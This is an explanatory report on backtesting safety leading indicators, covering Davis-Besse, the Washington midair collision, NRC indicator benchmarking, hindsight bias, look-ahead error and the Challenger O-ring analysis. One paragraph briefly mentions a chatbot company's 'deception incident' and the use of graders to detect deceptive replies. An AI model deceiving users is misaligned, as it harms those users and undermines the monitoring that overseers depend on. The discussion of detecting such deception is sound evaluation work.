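NRC inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about the boric acid on the head and the clogged air monitors. They did not recognise that these could point to a serious problem, so they did not fully pass the information on. NRC officials told GAO that even if the inspectors had fully passed it on, the agency would have acted only if it considered the signs a significant safety concern.

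The NRC also had an estimate of the risk of letting the reactor run on, and it was above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC made the estimate after the plant's owner asked, in late 2001, to delay the nozzle inspection until the end of March. It had considered ordering a shutdown but compromised on mid-February. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low and so uncertain that its value was questionable, which is a fair criticism but hardly justifies the delay.

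Plant staff cleaned the coolers and replaced the filters, which kept the equipment working but did not remove the cause.

At Washington, the FAA's reviewers classified none of the 874 flagged encounters as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. Homendy explained in her testimony that the reviewers mostly looked at whether anyone had broken a rule. Under visual separation, two aircraft could pass very close together without breaking one.

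The airport's controllers had identified the danger without any statistics. After the near collision in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation from senior managers. The group also asked for warnings on the helicopter chart where conflicts were likely, including the area where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" referred to hazards on the ground. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the failure to act on such recommendations as part of the probable cause.

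A monthly count might have strengthened the controllers' case, since managers can dismiss an opinion more easily than a figure from their own radar. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering collision alerts on airliners, which is a little evidence that such information changes behaviour. But people easily get used to an alarm that sounds nearly every month. Homendy cites a 2007 study that estimated that 81 to 87% of the conflict alerts air traffic controllers receive were a nuisance, and warned that such high rates may make controllers respond poorly to the critical ones. A conflict alert sounded in the Washington tower before the collision, and controllers there had described such alerts as common.

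The FAA closed the dangerous part of Route 4 within weeks of the accident. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, which would make it possible to compare airports. The FAA would still have to decide how high an airport's rate of close encounters can get before the routes must change, and who must change them.

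## Scoring an indicator by hits, false alarms and lead time

Once an investigator has readings for the accidents and the control periods, scoring the indicator is mostly counting. But choices made before the counting can make the indicator look much more or less useful than it is.

### Four numbers from one table

Suppose a company has ten years of records from 20 storage sites, or 200 site-years. Six of these site-years led up to a serious overflow and the other 194 were quiet. For each one, the investigator checks whether the indicator raised an alarm at any time. The invented results are:

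| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| No accident | 40 | 154 | 194 |
| Total | 45 | 155 | 200 |

Four numbers summarise the table:

- Hit rate = accidents with an alarm beforehand ÷ all accidents = 5 ÷ 6 = 83%
- False-alarm rate = quiet site-years with an alarm ÷ all quiet site-years = 40 ÷ 194 = 21%
- Likelihood ratio = hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate = 0.83 ÷ 0.21 = about 4
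- Share of alarms followed by an accident = 5 ÷ 45 = 11%

The likelihood ratio means an alarm was four times as common before an accident as in a quiet year. A ratio of 1 would make the indicator worthless. Multiplying the ordinary odds of an accident by this ratio gives the odds after an alarm. Here the ordinary odds are 6 to 194, or about 1 to 32, so the odds after an alarm are about 1 to 8, which is the 11% probability in the last line.

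The hit rate is easily confused with the share of alarms followed by an accident. A manager told that an indicator catches 83% of accidents may expect an accident after most alarms, yet eight out of nine alarms here were false. Most alarms are false because accidents are rare. Even if the false-alarm rate were only 5%, two thirds of the alarms would still be false.

An indicator like this can still be worth using. If investigating an alarm costs $20,000 and always finds and fixes the cause of a coming overflow, the company pays $180,000 for each accident it prevents. If investigators find the cause only half the time, it pays $360,000. Either could be much less than the cost of an overflow at a large fuel tank. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only one of the 155 site-years without one ended in an accident.

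### What the accidents alone would have shown

Accident files alone cannot show whether an indicator is useful, because they omit its false alarms. An investigator who had only the six accident files would find an alarm in five of them and probably recommend the indicator. A second indicator that sounded before the same five accidents, and also in 162 of the 194 quiet site-years, would produce the same six files. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, so an alarm from it would not change the estimated chance of an accident.

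Six accidents are also too few to measure the hit rate well. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 6 runs from about 36% to 99.6%, so the indicator might miss most accidents or almost none. The false-alarm rate has a much narrower interval, about 15% to 27%, because there are many quiet site-years.

The table is still good evidence that the indicator has some value. If alarms were unrelated to accidents, the chance that at least five of the six accidents would fall in the 45 site-years with an alarm would be about 1 in 400. But the table gives little idea of how many future accidents will happen without an alarm.

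### Choosing control periods

A control period must be a time when an accident could have happened. A site that received no deliveries for a year could not have had an overflow during a delivery, so the absence of alarms that year is little evidence that the indicator avoids false alarms. The months just after an accident are also poor controls, because staff are likely to be checking equipment that they normally neglect.

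If reconstructing all 194 quiet site-years would take too long, the investigator can draw a random sample. Suppose the indicator sounded in five of 24 sampled site-years. The false-alarm rate is still 21%, but with five alarms before accidents and five in quiet periods, half of all alarms seem to precede an accident. That share is too high because the sample leaves out most of the quiet years. The investigator has to calculate the true share from the likelihood ratio and the real frequency of accidents, as above.

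Site-years from the same site are not independent. The 40 false alarms might all come from four sites where the indicator was in alarm for the whole decade. If the accidents happened at similar sites, the indicator would identify dangerous places without showing when an accident was near, as with the steady rate of close encounters at Reagan National. The investigator can check whether the indicator also predicts timing by comparing the year before each accident with earlier quiet years at the same site.

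### How long an alarm counts

The investigator must also choose a window, the time within which an accident has to follow an alarm for the alarm to count as a hit. A long window inflates the hit rate. Suppose a useless indicator sounds at random in 5% of months. The chance that it sounds at least once in *w* months is 1 − 0.95^*w*, which is 14% for three months, 46% for a year and 71% for two years. If the investigator compared the two years before each accident with single quiet months, this indicator would have a likelihood ratio of 14 (71% divided by 5%). Control periods therefore need to be as long as the window.

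The results should list the lead time of each hit separately. Suppose the five alarms in the example came 11 months, eight months, five months, six weeks and four days before the overflow. The average is about five months, but the site needs two weeks for repairs, so the last alarm came too late and the useful hit rate is 67%. A long average lead time is not evidence that an indicator works, because an alarm that sounds once at random in a one-year window will come, on average, six months before the accident.

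The right window depends on how quickly a reading goes out of date. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) investigated this at a multinational chemical manufacturer that surveyed its employees in 2007 about safety climate, meaning how much priority they thought the organisation gave to safety. The researchers linked 7,467 responses from 42 sites to more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before and after the survey.

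The researchers calculated how much of the variation in incident rates among sites the survey scores explained, after allowing for other differences such as the hazards of each site's processes. They did this for incidents in the first month after the survey, the first two months, and so on up to 24 months. Minor incidents needed first aid at most or caused less than $10,000 of damage. More severe ones included broken bones and damage of up to $150,000.

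| Months of incidents counted | More severe incidents explained | Minor incidents explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| 24 | 0.9% | 5.4% |

Bergman and colleagues concluded that the survey stops predicting the more severe incidents after three months, and recommended that companies repeat such surveys at least quarterly. Anyone using the usual one-year window would have concluded that the survey could not predict these incidents at all.

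The general point about windows is sound, but the three-month figure is weakly supported. With only 42 sites, the researchers did not rely on tests of statistical significance and treated any effect above 1% as worth interpreting. In their month-by-month coefficients, nearly all of the three-month relationship came from the first and third months and almost none from the second. That looks more like chance than a survey gradually going out of date. The company's worst incidents, which included deaths and damage above $150,000, were too rare to analyse.

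Over a full year, a much simpler indicator, the rate of more severe incidents in the year before the survey, would also have done better than the survey. Its correlation with the rate in the year after the survey was 0.71, compared with 0.08 for the survey itself. A backtest should always include a simple, inexpensive indicator for comparison, because an expensive one that predicts no better than last year's count is hard to justify.

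*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, apparently uses the same survey. It matches answers from 62 sites to records of spills and other environmental incidents, fires and property damage from the year before the survey and the year after. Sites where employees thought routine housekeeping was good had fewer of the more severe environmental incidents. The correlation was −0.28 for the year before and −0.42 for the year after.

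Housekeeping ratings correlated with incidents in the earlier year as well as the later one, so they may not be a warning sign. Some sites may have more incidents every year, or employees may rate housekeeping poorly because they remember a recent spill. The correlation with later incidents was stronger, which is slight evidence that the ratings do predict incidents, but the difference is small for 62 sites.

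### The cost of trying many indicators

Payne and colleagues tested 12 survey questions against environmental incidents of four levels of severity that occurred before and after the survey. Seven of the resulting 96 correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level. If none of the questions were related to incidents, chance alone would produce about five significant correlations.

Some of the seven may not be flukes. Four involve housekeeping, and the correlation of −0.42 has a p-value of about 0.0007. That correlation narrowly fails the strictest common correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, but it would pass if the researchers had planned to look only at the 48 correlations with later incidents. How convincing the result is therefore depends partly on what they intended to test.

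The problem is worse with rare accidents. A useless indicator that is in alarm 20% of the time will sound before all three of three accidents with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. An investigator who had tested only that indicator could reasonably be impressed. But if the investigator tries 50 independent useless indicators, the probability that at least one of them gets a perfect score is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^50 = 33%

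NASA was gathering 600 metrics each month before it lost Columbia. With that many indicators, the probability that at least one would score perfectly by luck is 99%, and about five would be expected to. Real indicators overlap, so 600 metrics are equivalent to fewer independent ones. But every extra threshold or window an investigator tries is another chance to get a good score by luck.

Testing against more accidents makes a chance success much less likely. The same useless indicator has a 0.16% chance of sounding before at least five of six accidents, and there is an 8% chance that at least one of 50 such indicators would do so. If there are no more accidents to add, the investigator can still report how many indicators, thresholds and windows anyone tried, including those that failed. Leveson's method also helps because it produces a shorter list of indicators and gives a reason for each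 before anyone looks at the results.

The best remedy is to test the chosen indicator on new data. *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* used records from 261 oil and gas contractors to build a model that predicts their injury rates. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.73, and the model also fitted data from other contractors well. Such a test was possible because recordable injuries are common, but few industries have enough disasters to divide into one set for choosing an indicator and another for testing it.

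### Alarms that prevent accidents

Suppose staff in the worked example had responded to every alarm and prevented the five accidents that followed alarms. The only accident left would be the one without an alarm, so the hit rate would be 0 out of 1, and the false-alarm rate would rise to 45 out of 199, or 23%. Anyone judging the indicator by this score might conclude that the company should abandon it, even though the indicator itself would be the same.

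A newly proposed indicator mostly avoids this problem, because nobody was responding to its alarms during the years in the backtest. But staff may still have noticed the same fault another way and repaired it.

If the indicator was already in use, records of what staff found after each alarm can help show which apparently false alarms were correct. Suppose staff found and repaired broken warning devices after 12 of 40 such alarms. The indicator was right in those 12 cases even though no tank overflowed.

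But the investigator can't simply count those 12 as hits, because staff may have looked for broken devices only after alarms. Devices were probably broken in some silent site-years too, so a fair comparison needs equally thorough tests from a random sample of those years. If records of such tests exist for 40 silent site-years and show broken devices in two, the rate is 5%, compared with 30% after the apparently false alarms. That difference would be good evidence for the indicator, even without any accidents.

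Managers could also abuse this argument by claiming that every false alarm may have prevented an accident, so an alarm should get credit only if someone found a real fault.

### How the NRC tested its indicators

The NRC did much of this scoring with real plants before it introduced its colour-coded indicators in 2000. It had too few accidents to score against, so it used the judgement of its senior managers. They met periodically to discuss plants that worried them and, according to NRC (1999), aimed to act before problems turned into significant events. They put the worst performers on a watch list, sent "trending letters" to plants in decline and formally recognised superior ones.

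The agency's commissioners first asked for the error rates of a statistical model that nominated plants for these discussions. The model compared eight variables at each plant with the industry average over six quarters. A plant became a candidate if at least two variables were more than one standard deviation worse than average. Callan (1998), in *Response to Staff Requirements Memorandum of October 24, 1997*, reports that out of 100 plants, the model would flag 20. The managers would discuss 17 of those, along with five that the model had missed. This gives a hit rate of 77%, a false-alarm rate of 4% and a likelihood ratio of about 20.

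The staff considered requiring three bad variables, which brought false alarms and misses closest to equal. They chose two because that reduced misses without adding many false alarms. This was sensible, since an unnecessary discussion does much less harm than neglecting a plant that needs attention. Averages over four, six and eight quarters performed similarly.

These impressive figures measure only how well the model agreed with the managers. A "false alarm" was a plant that the model flagged but the managers did not discuss, and such a plant was not necessarily safe. The staff had also chosen the model's settings to minimise errors on the historical record. In a trial at the January 1998 meeting, the model flagged every plant that was put on the watch list, but its results had also influenced which plants were discussed. The staff asked the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations for its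 index of plant performance to use as an independent measure, but the institute refused to provide it.

The next test used the indicators proposed for the colour scheme. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the agency set the threshold between green and white at a value that would leave about 95% of plants in green. Where possible, it used risk models to set the more serious thresholds. For instance, an indicator turns yellow at a value that would add about 10⁻⁵ per year to core damage frequency.

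Travers (1999), in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, describes how the staff applied these thresholds to past data from 33 plants, 17 chosen by the agency and 16 by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. For three of the indicators, the table shows how many plants left the green band at some point, mostly between 1993 and 1997.

| Group | Safety system failures | Large power changes | Safety systems out of service |
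|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Average | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Declining | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Watch list | 14 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 4 of 13 |

The count of safety system failures, which turned white at more than five a year, separated the groups well, but the time that safety systems spent out of service did not. Comparing the worst plants only with the best makes the test too easy. The out-of-service indicator flagged 31% of watch-list plants and none of the superior plants, so an investigator who used only the superior plants as controls might have approved it. However, it also flagged five of the six average plants.

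The hit rate also fell sharply when the staff required an advance warning. All 14 watch-list plants had turned white for safety system failures at some time, but only six did so in the year before the managers listed them. Lowering the threshold from five failures to three would have raised this to 12, and only one more of the 33 plants would have turned white at any time in the period. However, the staff counted plants rather than plant-years, so a plant that turned white once counted the same as one that stayed white for five years. The lower threshold could therefore have added more false alarms than this count shows.

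Some of the six hits may have been coincidences. The staff judged that seven of the 14 plants had problems that indicators ought to detect, and the count of safety system failures gave advance warning at only two of these. The other four hits were at plants whose problems the staff thought inspectors would be more likely to find. Frequent failures may reflect poor management in general, in which case these hits may still count, but the benchmarking cannot distinguish this from coincidence.

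The staff also tested the indicators against a measure that did not depend on the managers' opinions. For 11 precursors from 1995 to 1997 with a conditional core damage probability above 10⁻⁵, they checked the plant's indicators in the year before. At least one indicator had turned white before four of the 11 precursors, a hit rate of 36% with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 69%. In three of those four cases, the only indicator that had turned white was the number of large power changes.

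The indicators most closely connected to the faults did worse. Two of the four precursors that followed a warning involved emergency generators, and the generator indicator was well inside the green band before both. In four other precursors, part of the backup water supply to the steam generators was unavailable, and the indicator for that system had also been green beforehand. The staff did not report how often plants without a precursor had a white indicator in a given year, so these results don't show whether 36% is better than chance.

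Travers acknowledges that the main comparison is valid only if the senior managers "identified the right plants at the right time". They may have missed Davis-Besse, which was in the average group. The test therefore counted its green readings as correct, although a nozzle had probably begun to leak by then. The NRC was also already counting safety system failures, and that count could have influenced the managers, which would make its agreement with their ratings less impressive.

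The staff nevertheless used the results to choose the final set. They added safety system failures, which had done best, and dropped the industry group's count of safety system activations, which added no new information. They did not test the revised set on other plants, but they planned a pilot programme and warned that some serious events would still occur with little or no prior change in the indicators.

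The NRC later checked a new indicator, which counts emergency shutdowns with complications, against precursors from 2003 and 2004. The NRC reports that the indicator picked up every precursor that involved a shutdown, where there was enough information to score it. On separate data from 1995 to 2000, the indicator would have turned white for about 5% of plants. The shutdowns it counted were part of the precursors themselves, so the test shows that it detects a serious shutdown once it has happened, with a lead time of zero.

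## Hindsight bias and how to limit it

When NRC staff tested their proposed indicators on past data, they already knew which plants had ended up on the watch list. Almost everyone who runs a backtest has similar knowledge of the outcome, which can distort the result even if the investigator is honest and the arithmetic is correct.

### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints a 1975 paper that reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students at two Israeli universities read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what really happened. For three of these groups, the stated outcome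 was false.

Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%. Telling students that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using two historical events and two psychiatric cases. In all 24, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

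In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so the students could not set aside what they knew.

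The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution "only after sharp reverses" received an average rating of 4.3 from students who did not know the outcome, 5.8 from those told of a British victory and 4.1 from those told of a Gurkha victory. Investigators make much the same judgement when they read an accident file and decide which facts would have made a good indicator.

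Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. As Fischhoff acknowledges, a Gurkha victory might teach someone about wars of that kind. The second and third experiments are better evidence of bias because the students were trying to reproduce the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and Fischhoff could compare their attempts with the actual answers.

### How large the bias is

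Later reviews confirmed the bias but found it modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. It estimated that at most 7 to 27% of people would decide differently because of the bias, depending on the task. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) used 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results agree fairly well, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

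Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues that found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered replication with 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference, and its combined estimate was only 0.12.

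None of these studies measured the bias in people who had spent months investigating an accident, and it could well be larger for them. According to Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, people show more of it when more time has passed and when they have a coherent story that explains the outcome. A good accident report provides such a story, and investigators often add an animation. In one experiment, an animation of a road accident more than doubled the bias compared with text and a diagram.

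Roese and Vohs also describe an experiment relevant to lead time, in which participants repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome while they watched or read about a series of events, and later tried to reproduce their estimates. They accurately remembered the pattern of their growing confidence but placed it too early. The events took less than a minute, so the size of the shift means little for a reactor that corroded over years. However, if investigators make the same kind of error, they will think a warning became clear earlier than it did.

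### Whether people can correct for it

Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has "no discernible effect" and that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work better.

The most promising technique is to ask people to explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. The technique can backfire if people have to think of too many alternatives, because they may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three.

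Roese and Vohs call this technique consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Their comparison combined attempts of every kind, so ineffective techniques could have masked an effective one. Their finding is still a reason not to rely on this technique alone.

Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. The 1991 review found less bias among people familiar with the task, but the 2004 review found no relationship between expertise and bias. Roese and Vohs suggest that experts do better in fields where they get frequent, clear feedback, such as weather forecasting. People who investigate rare disasters seldom get such feedback.

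### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias affects how likely or foreseeable an event seems. A related error, outcome bias, leads people to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even if they know exactly what the decision-maker knew about the risks. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this with medical decisions and monetary gambles.

Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated part of it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. Either the man or his doctor chose the operation, and participants rated that choice from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.8 if the operation succeeded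 and 0.7 if it failed.

The risk was 8% in both versions, so the choice was equally good in both. Even participants who said the outcome should not influence their rating gave higher ratings after a success, although there were only 44 of them. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch argue in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that outcome bias and hindsight bias are independent effects, so correcting one may not correct the other.

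Outcome bias mostly affects indicators based on opinions of how people performed. Suppose an investigator asks experts to rate a storage site's maintenance decisions in past years. If the experts know which years ended in an overflow, they will probably rate the same decisions lower in those years. The ratings will then appear to predict overflows. Ratings that inspectors gave before the overflows would not have this problem.

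### Where hindsight enters a backtest

Hindsight can affect a backtest as early as the choice of indicator, before anyone counts hits and false alarms. In 2000 a Concorde crashed near Paris after running over a piece of metal on the runway, which made runway debris an obvious indicator to count. Corcoran found about half a dozen recorded precursors involving debris, burst tyres or both, and asked whether Concordes had also taken off safely with unrecorded debris on the runway. Without an estimate of how often that happened, an investigator cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

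Hindsight also affects how investigators read ambiguous records. Suppose a technician's note reads "level gauge slow to respond, reset". An investigator who knows that the tank overflowed a month later would see the note as a record of a failing gauge, but might skip over it in a year without an accident.

A small difference in how investigators read ambiguous notes can make a worthless indicator look good. Suppose an indicator is in alarm in 20% of site-years, whether or not an accident follows, and 30% of the site-years without an alarm contain an ambiguous note. An investigator who counts the notes as alarms only before accidents will get a hit rate of 20% + (80% × 30%) = 44% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The likelihood ratio rises from 1 to 2.2, although the indicator has no relation to accidents.

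The threshold is also easy to adjust after an accident. If staff completed 93% of their tests on time in the month before an overflow, a threshold of 95% will seem natural to anyone who has seen that figure. If they completed 96%, the investigator may decide that only 98% was ever acceptable. Either threshold might be reasonable, but the investigator should not base the choice on the accident.

The lead time of a warning depends on when the warning is said to have started. Suppose an indicator fell below its threshold in March, recovered in April and fell again in September, and a tank overflowed in December. Someone who knows about the overflow may date the warning from March and report a lead time of nine months. A rule that measures from the start of the last continuous alarm before the accident gives three months, and the investigator can apply the same rule to periods without an accident.

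### Look-ahead error

Look-ahead error and hindsight bias need different remedies. Look-ahead error is a fault in the data, so it can occur even when a computer program runs the test. Hindsight bias can affect a person's judgment even when every record is correctly dated.

Some look-ahead errors are hard to spot because every reading is correct. Suppose an investigator has ten years of readings and sets the threshold so that the worst 5% count as alarms. Nobody in the third year could have calculated that threshold, since it depends on readings from the following seven years. A fair test would set each month's threshold using only earlier readings.

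Databases can also introduce hindsight bias if staff correct old entries without keeping the originals. The corrected value may be more accurate, but it is not what a manager would have seen at the time. A reconstruction of what an organization could have known must also allow for delays, such as the months PSA Airlines waited for shared safety data.

The chatbot company from earlier could make a look-ahead error by running its newest grader over old conversations. If staff trained that grader on examples from a deception incident, it might flag similar replies from the weeks before the incident that the grader in use at the time would have missed. This could still show whether the new grader detects that kind of deception, but not that the company could have had a warning before the incident. It is also weak evidence that the grader will catch other kinds of deception.

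### What the Challenger data could have shown

The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The night before, NASA staff and engineers from Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had held a three-hour teleconference about how cold weather would affect the rings. The forecast for the launch was 31°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Thiokol at first advised against launching, but its managers reversed that advice.

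In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of what the data available before the launch could have shown. They had records from 23 earlier flights. Each shuttle had six joints of the kind that failed, and the table shows how many had signs of heat damage to their main O-ring.

| Launch temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged joints |
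|---|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
| 66 to 70°F | 10 | 2 | 2 of 60 |
| 72 to 81°F | 9 | 1 | 2 of 54 |
| Total | 23 | 7 | 9 of 138 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four being among the seven damaged flights would be about 1 in 250.

The statisticians used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the probability of damage at one joint and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted model is

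ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

This gives each joint a probability of damage of about 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. The expected number of damaged joints at 31°F is therefore about five out of six. The 31°F estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 16% to 99%.

Damage to the first O-ring in a joint would not necessarily have caused a disaster, because each joint had a second as a backup. After allowing for the chance that gas would also get past the backup, the statisticians estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic joint failure. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced this to about 2%.

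### The flights without damage

Thiokol left the flights without damage out of its analysis because it assumed they added no information, but the result depends on them. The seven flights with damage took place at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, and the coldest and the warmest each had two damaged joints. When the same model is fitted to only these seven flights, the probability of damage is about 21% at any temperature, so there is no reason to wait for a warmer day.

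Teachers at the University of Waterloo have used the teleconference to show students the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. Scoring an indicator without control periods is the same mistake. The cold flights are informative because so many warm flights had no damage.

### Lavine's objection

The statistician Michael Lavine objected to the estimate for 31°F because it requires extrapolating 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. Models that fit the flight data about equally well can give very different estimates at that temperature, and there is no way to tell from the data which model is right.

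A simple alternative model assumes that joints have one probability of damage below 65°F and another above it, with best estimates of 21% and 3.5%. It fits the 23 flights about as well as the logistic model, but at 31°F it predicts damage at about one joint instead of five. The 13% estimate for a catastrophic failure also depends on the choice of model, since it starts from the probability of damage.

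Despite Lavine's objection, there was still a case for waiting, and deciding to delay did not require a precise probability. In both models, a cold launch is much riskier than a warm one, and neither gives any reason to think that 31°F would be safer than 53°F.

### Whether this was foresight

The statisticians knew how the flight had ended, but two of their choices did not depend on that knowledge. They examined temperature, which the engineers had raised the night before the flight, and they used 31°F, which was the forecast. Using the actual launch temperature of about 36°F would have been a small look-ahead error.

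The definition of damage was less clear. On one flight, at 75°F, hot gas had blown past O-rings without eroding them. The statisticians counted this as damage, although counting only erosion would have made the link with cold, the explanation they were testing, look stronger.

The exercise is good evidence that people at the teleconference had enough data to justify a delay, but much weaker evidence that routine monitoring would have identified the problem in 1985. The shuttle had a long list of critical parts, and someone would have had to think of comparing O-ring damage with temperature before a cold forecast drew attention to it. A National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's risk methods after the accident also used the O-rings to illustrate trend analysis, which was a natural choice by then, but nobody would have known to make it before the accident.

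The outcome also does not confirm the 13% estimate. If the estimate was right, Challenger had about a seven in eight chance of avoiding this failure, so a safe landing would have been little evidence that the launch was a good decision.

### Freezing the data and blinding the coders

An organisation can prevent many look-ahead errors by saving a dated copy of its records every month. An investigator who wants to know what managers could have seen in June can then use the June copy. For periods before the organisation began saving copies, the investigator has to remove later corrections by hand and may miss some.

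An investigator can still interpret frozen data with hindsight. The best protection is to have someone else code the ambiguous records without knowing what happened next. The investigator cuts each file off at the same point, removes names and dates, mixes the accident files with the control files and gives them to at least two coders. This puts the coders in the same position as the students in Fischhoff's experiment who were not told the outcome.

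Blinding fails if the coders recognise the accident. Anyone who works in nuclear power would probably recognise Davis-Besse from rust-coloured boric acid on the reactor head. Accident files also tend to be thicker than control files, because investigators searched for every relevant document afterwards. Both sets of files should therefore contain the same types of record, and the accident files should leave out anything people found only because of the accident.

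The investigator can test the blinding by asking the coders to guess which files ended in an accident. With six accidents among 30 files, a coder who picks six at random will get about one right on average. A coder who gets five right may have recognised the cases, or the records may contain a real warning. Asking coders to explain their guesses can help to distinguish the two explanations.

Using an AI model as the coder makes blinding harder. If its training data include reports on the accident, the model may recognise the case even after the investigator removes every name. A model trained only on text from before the accident would avoid this, but there may be no capable model of that kind for older accidents. OpenAI has tried blinding on a related problem by having researchers forecast a model's behaviour without seeing the results.

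People who know the outcome have to make some of the judgements. They can at least use the technique from the physicians' study and write down two innocent explanations for each apparent warning before they score it. At Davis-Besse, leaking flanges were a plausible explanation for much of the boric acid.

### Fixing the rules and holding back accidents

Investigators can also write down the indicator, threshold, time window and coding rules before they look at any readings. Publishing this plan with a date lets others check that nobody changed it later. The plan prevents investigators from lowering a threshold to catch one more accident, and it limits how many indicators can succeed by luck.

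A plan written today can still contain hindsight, because its author knows about the famous accidents. After the 2025 collision near Washington, anybody planning a test of airport indicators would think of helicopters. One solution is to take the indicator from a document written before the accident, such as a design specification or a list of safety assumptions. For example, the designers of TCAS assumed a limit on traffic density, and that limit would qualify as an indicator for any later collision.

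Another safeguard is to hold back some accidents for a single final test. Ideally, these are the most recent ones, because people will use the indicator on future operations.

This test is weak when there are few accidents. Suppose an investigator has six accidents and holds back two. An indicator with a true hit rate of 60% will miss both 16% of the time, while a useless one that is in alarm 20% of the time will catch both 4% of the time. If the investigator changes the indicator after seeing the result, the two accidents are no longer a fresh test of it.

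Well-known accidents are difficult to hold back for testing because the investigator cannot forget them. Obscure precursors from other companies may make a better final test, even though they did less harm. The most convincing test uses events that happen after the investigator publishes the indicator, but this requires the long wait that backtesting was meant to avoid.

### Dated reference sets in drug safety

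Drug-safety researchers have a practical way to deal with part of this problem. Regulators collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug caused harm, and they use statistical methods to find drug–harm pairs that are reported unusually often. To test a method, researchers need a reference set, which is a list of drug–harm pairs that includes both known side effects and pairs thought to be unrelated.

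A simple list of known side effects makes the test too easy. Once a side effect becomes widely known, doctors look for it and report it more often. A method may then find a strong signal that exists only because of the publicity. This would be a look-ahead error, even though each report is genuine.

A dated reference set also records when each harm became officially recognised. Researchers can then remove all reports made after that date and test whether the method would have found a signal by then. Rave Harpaz and colleagues published such a set in 2014, using changes that the US Food and Drug Administration made to drug labels during 2013. It has 62 pairs of drugs and newly recognised harms, and 75 control pairs.

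The official date of a label change is not always an early enough cutoff. Doctors may have read about the side effect in a journal a year earlier, so the last reports before the change could already reflect publicity. The reports may also have prompted the label change, in which case finding a signal in them partly repeats the regulator's work. Some of the control pairs may also be real side effects that nobody has recognised yet.

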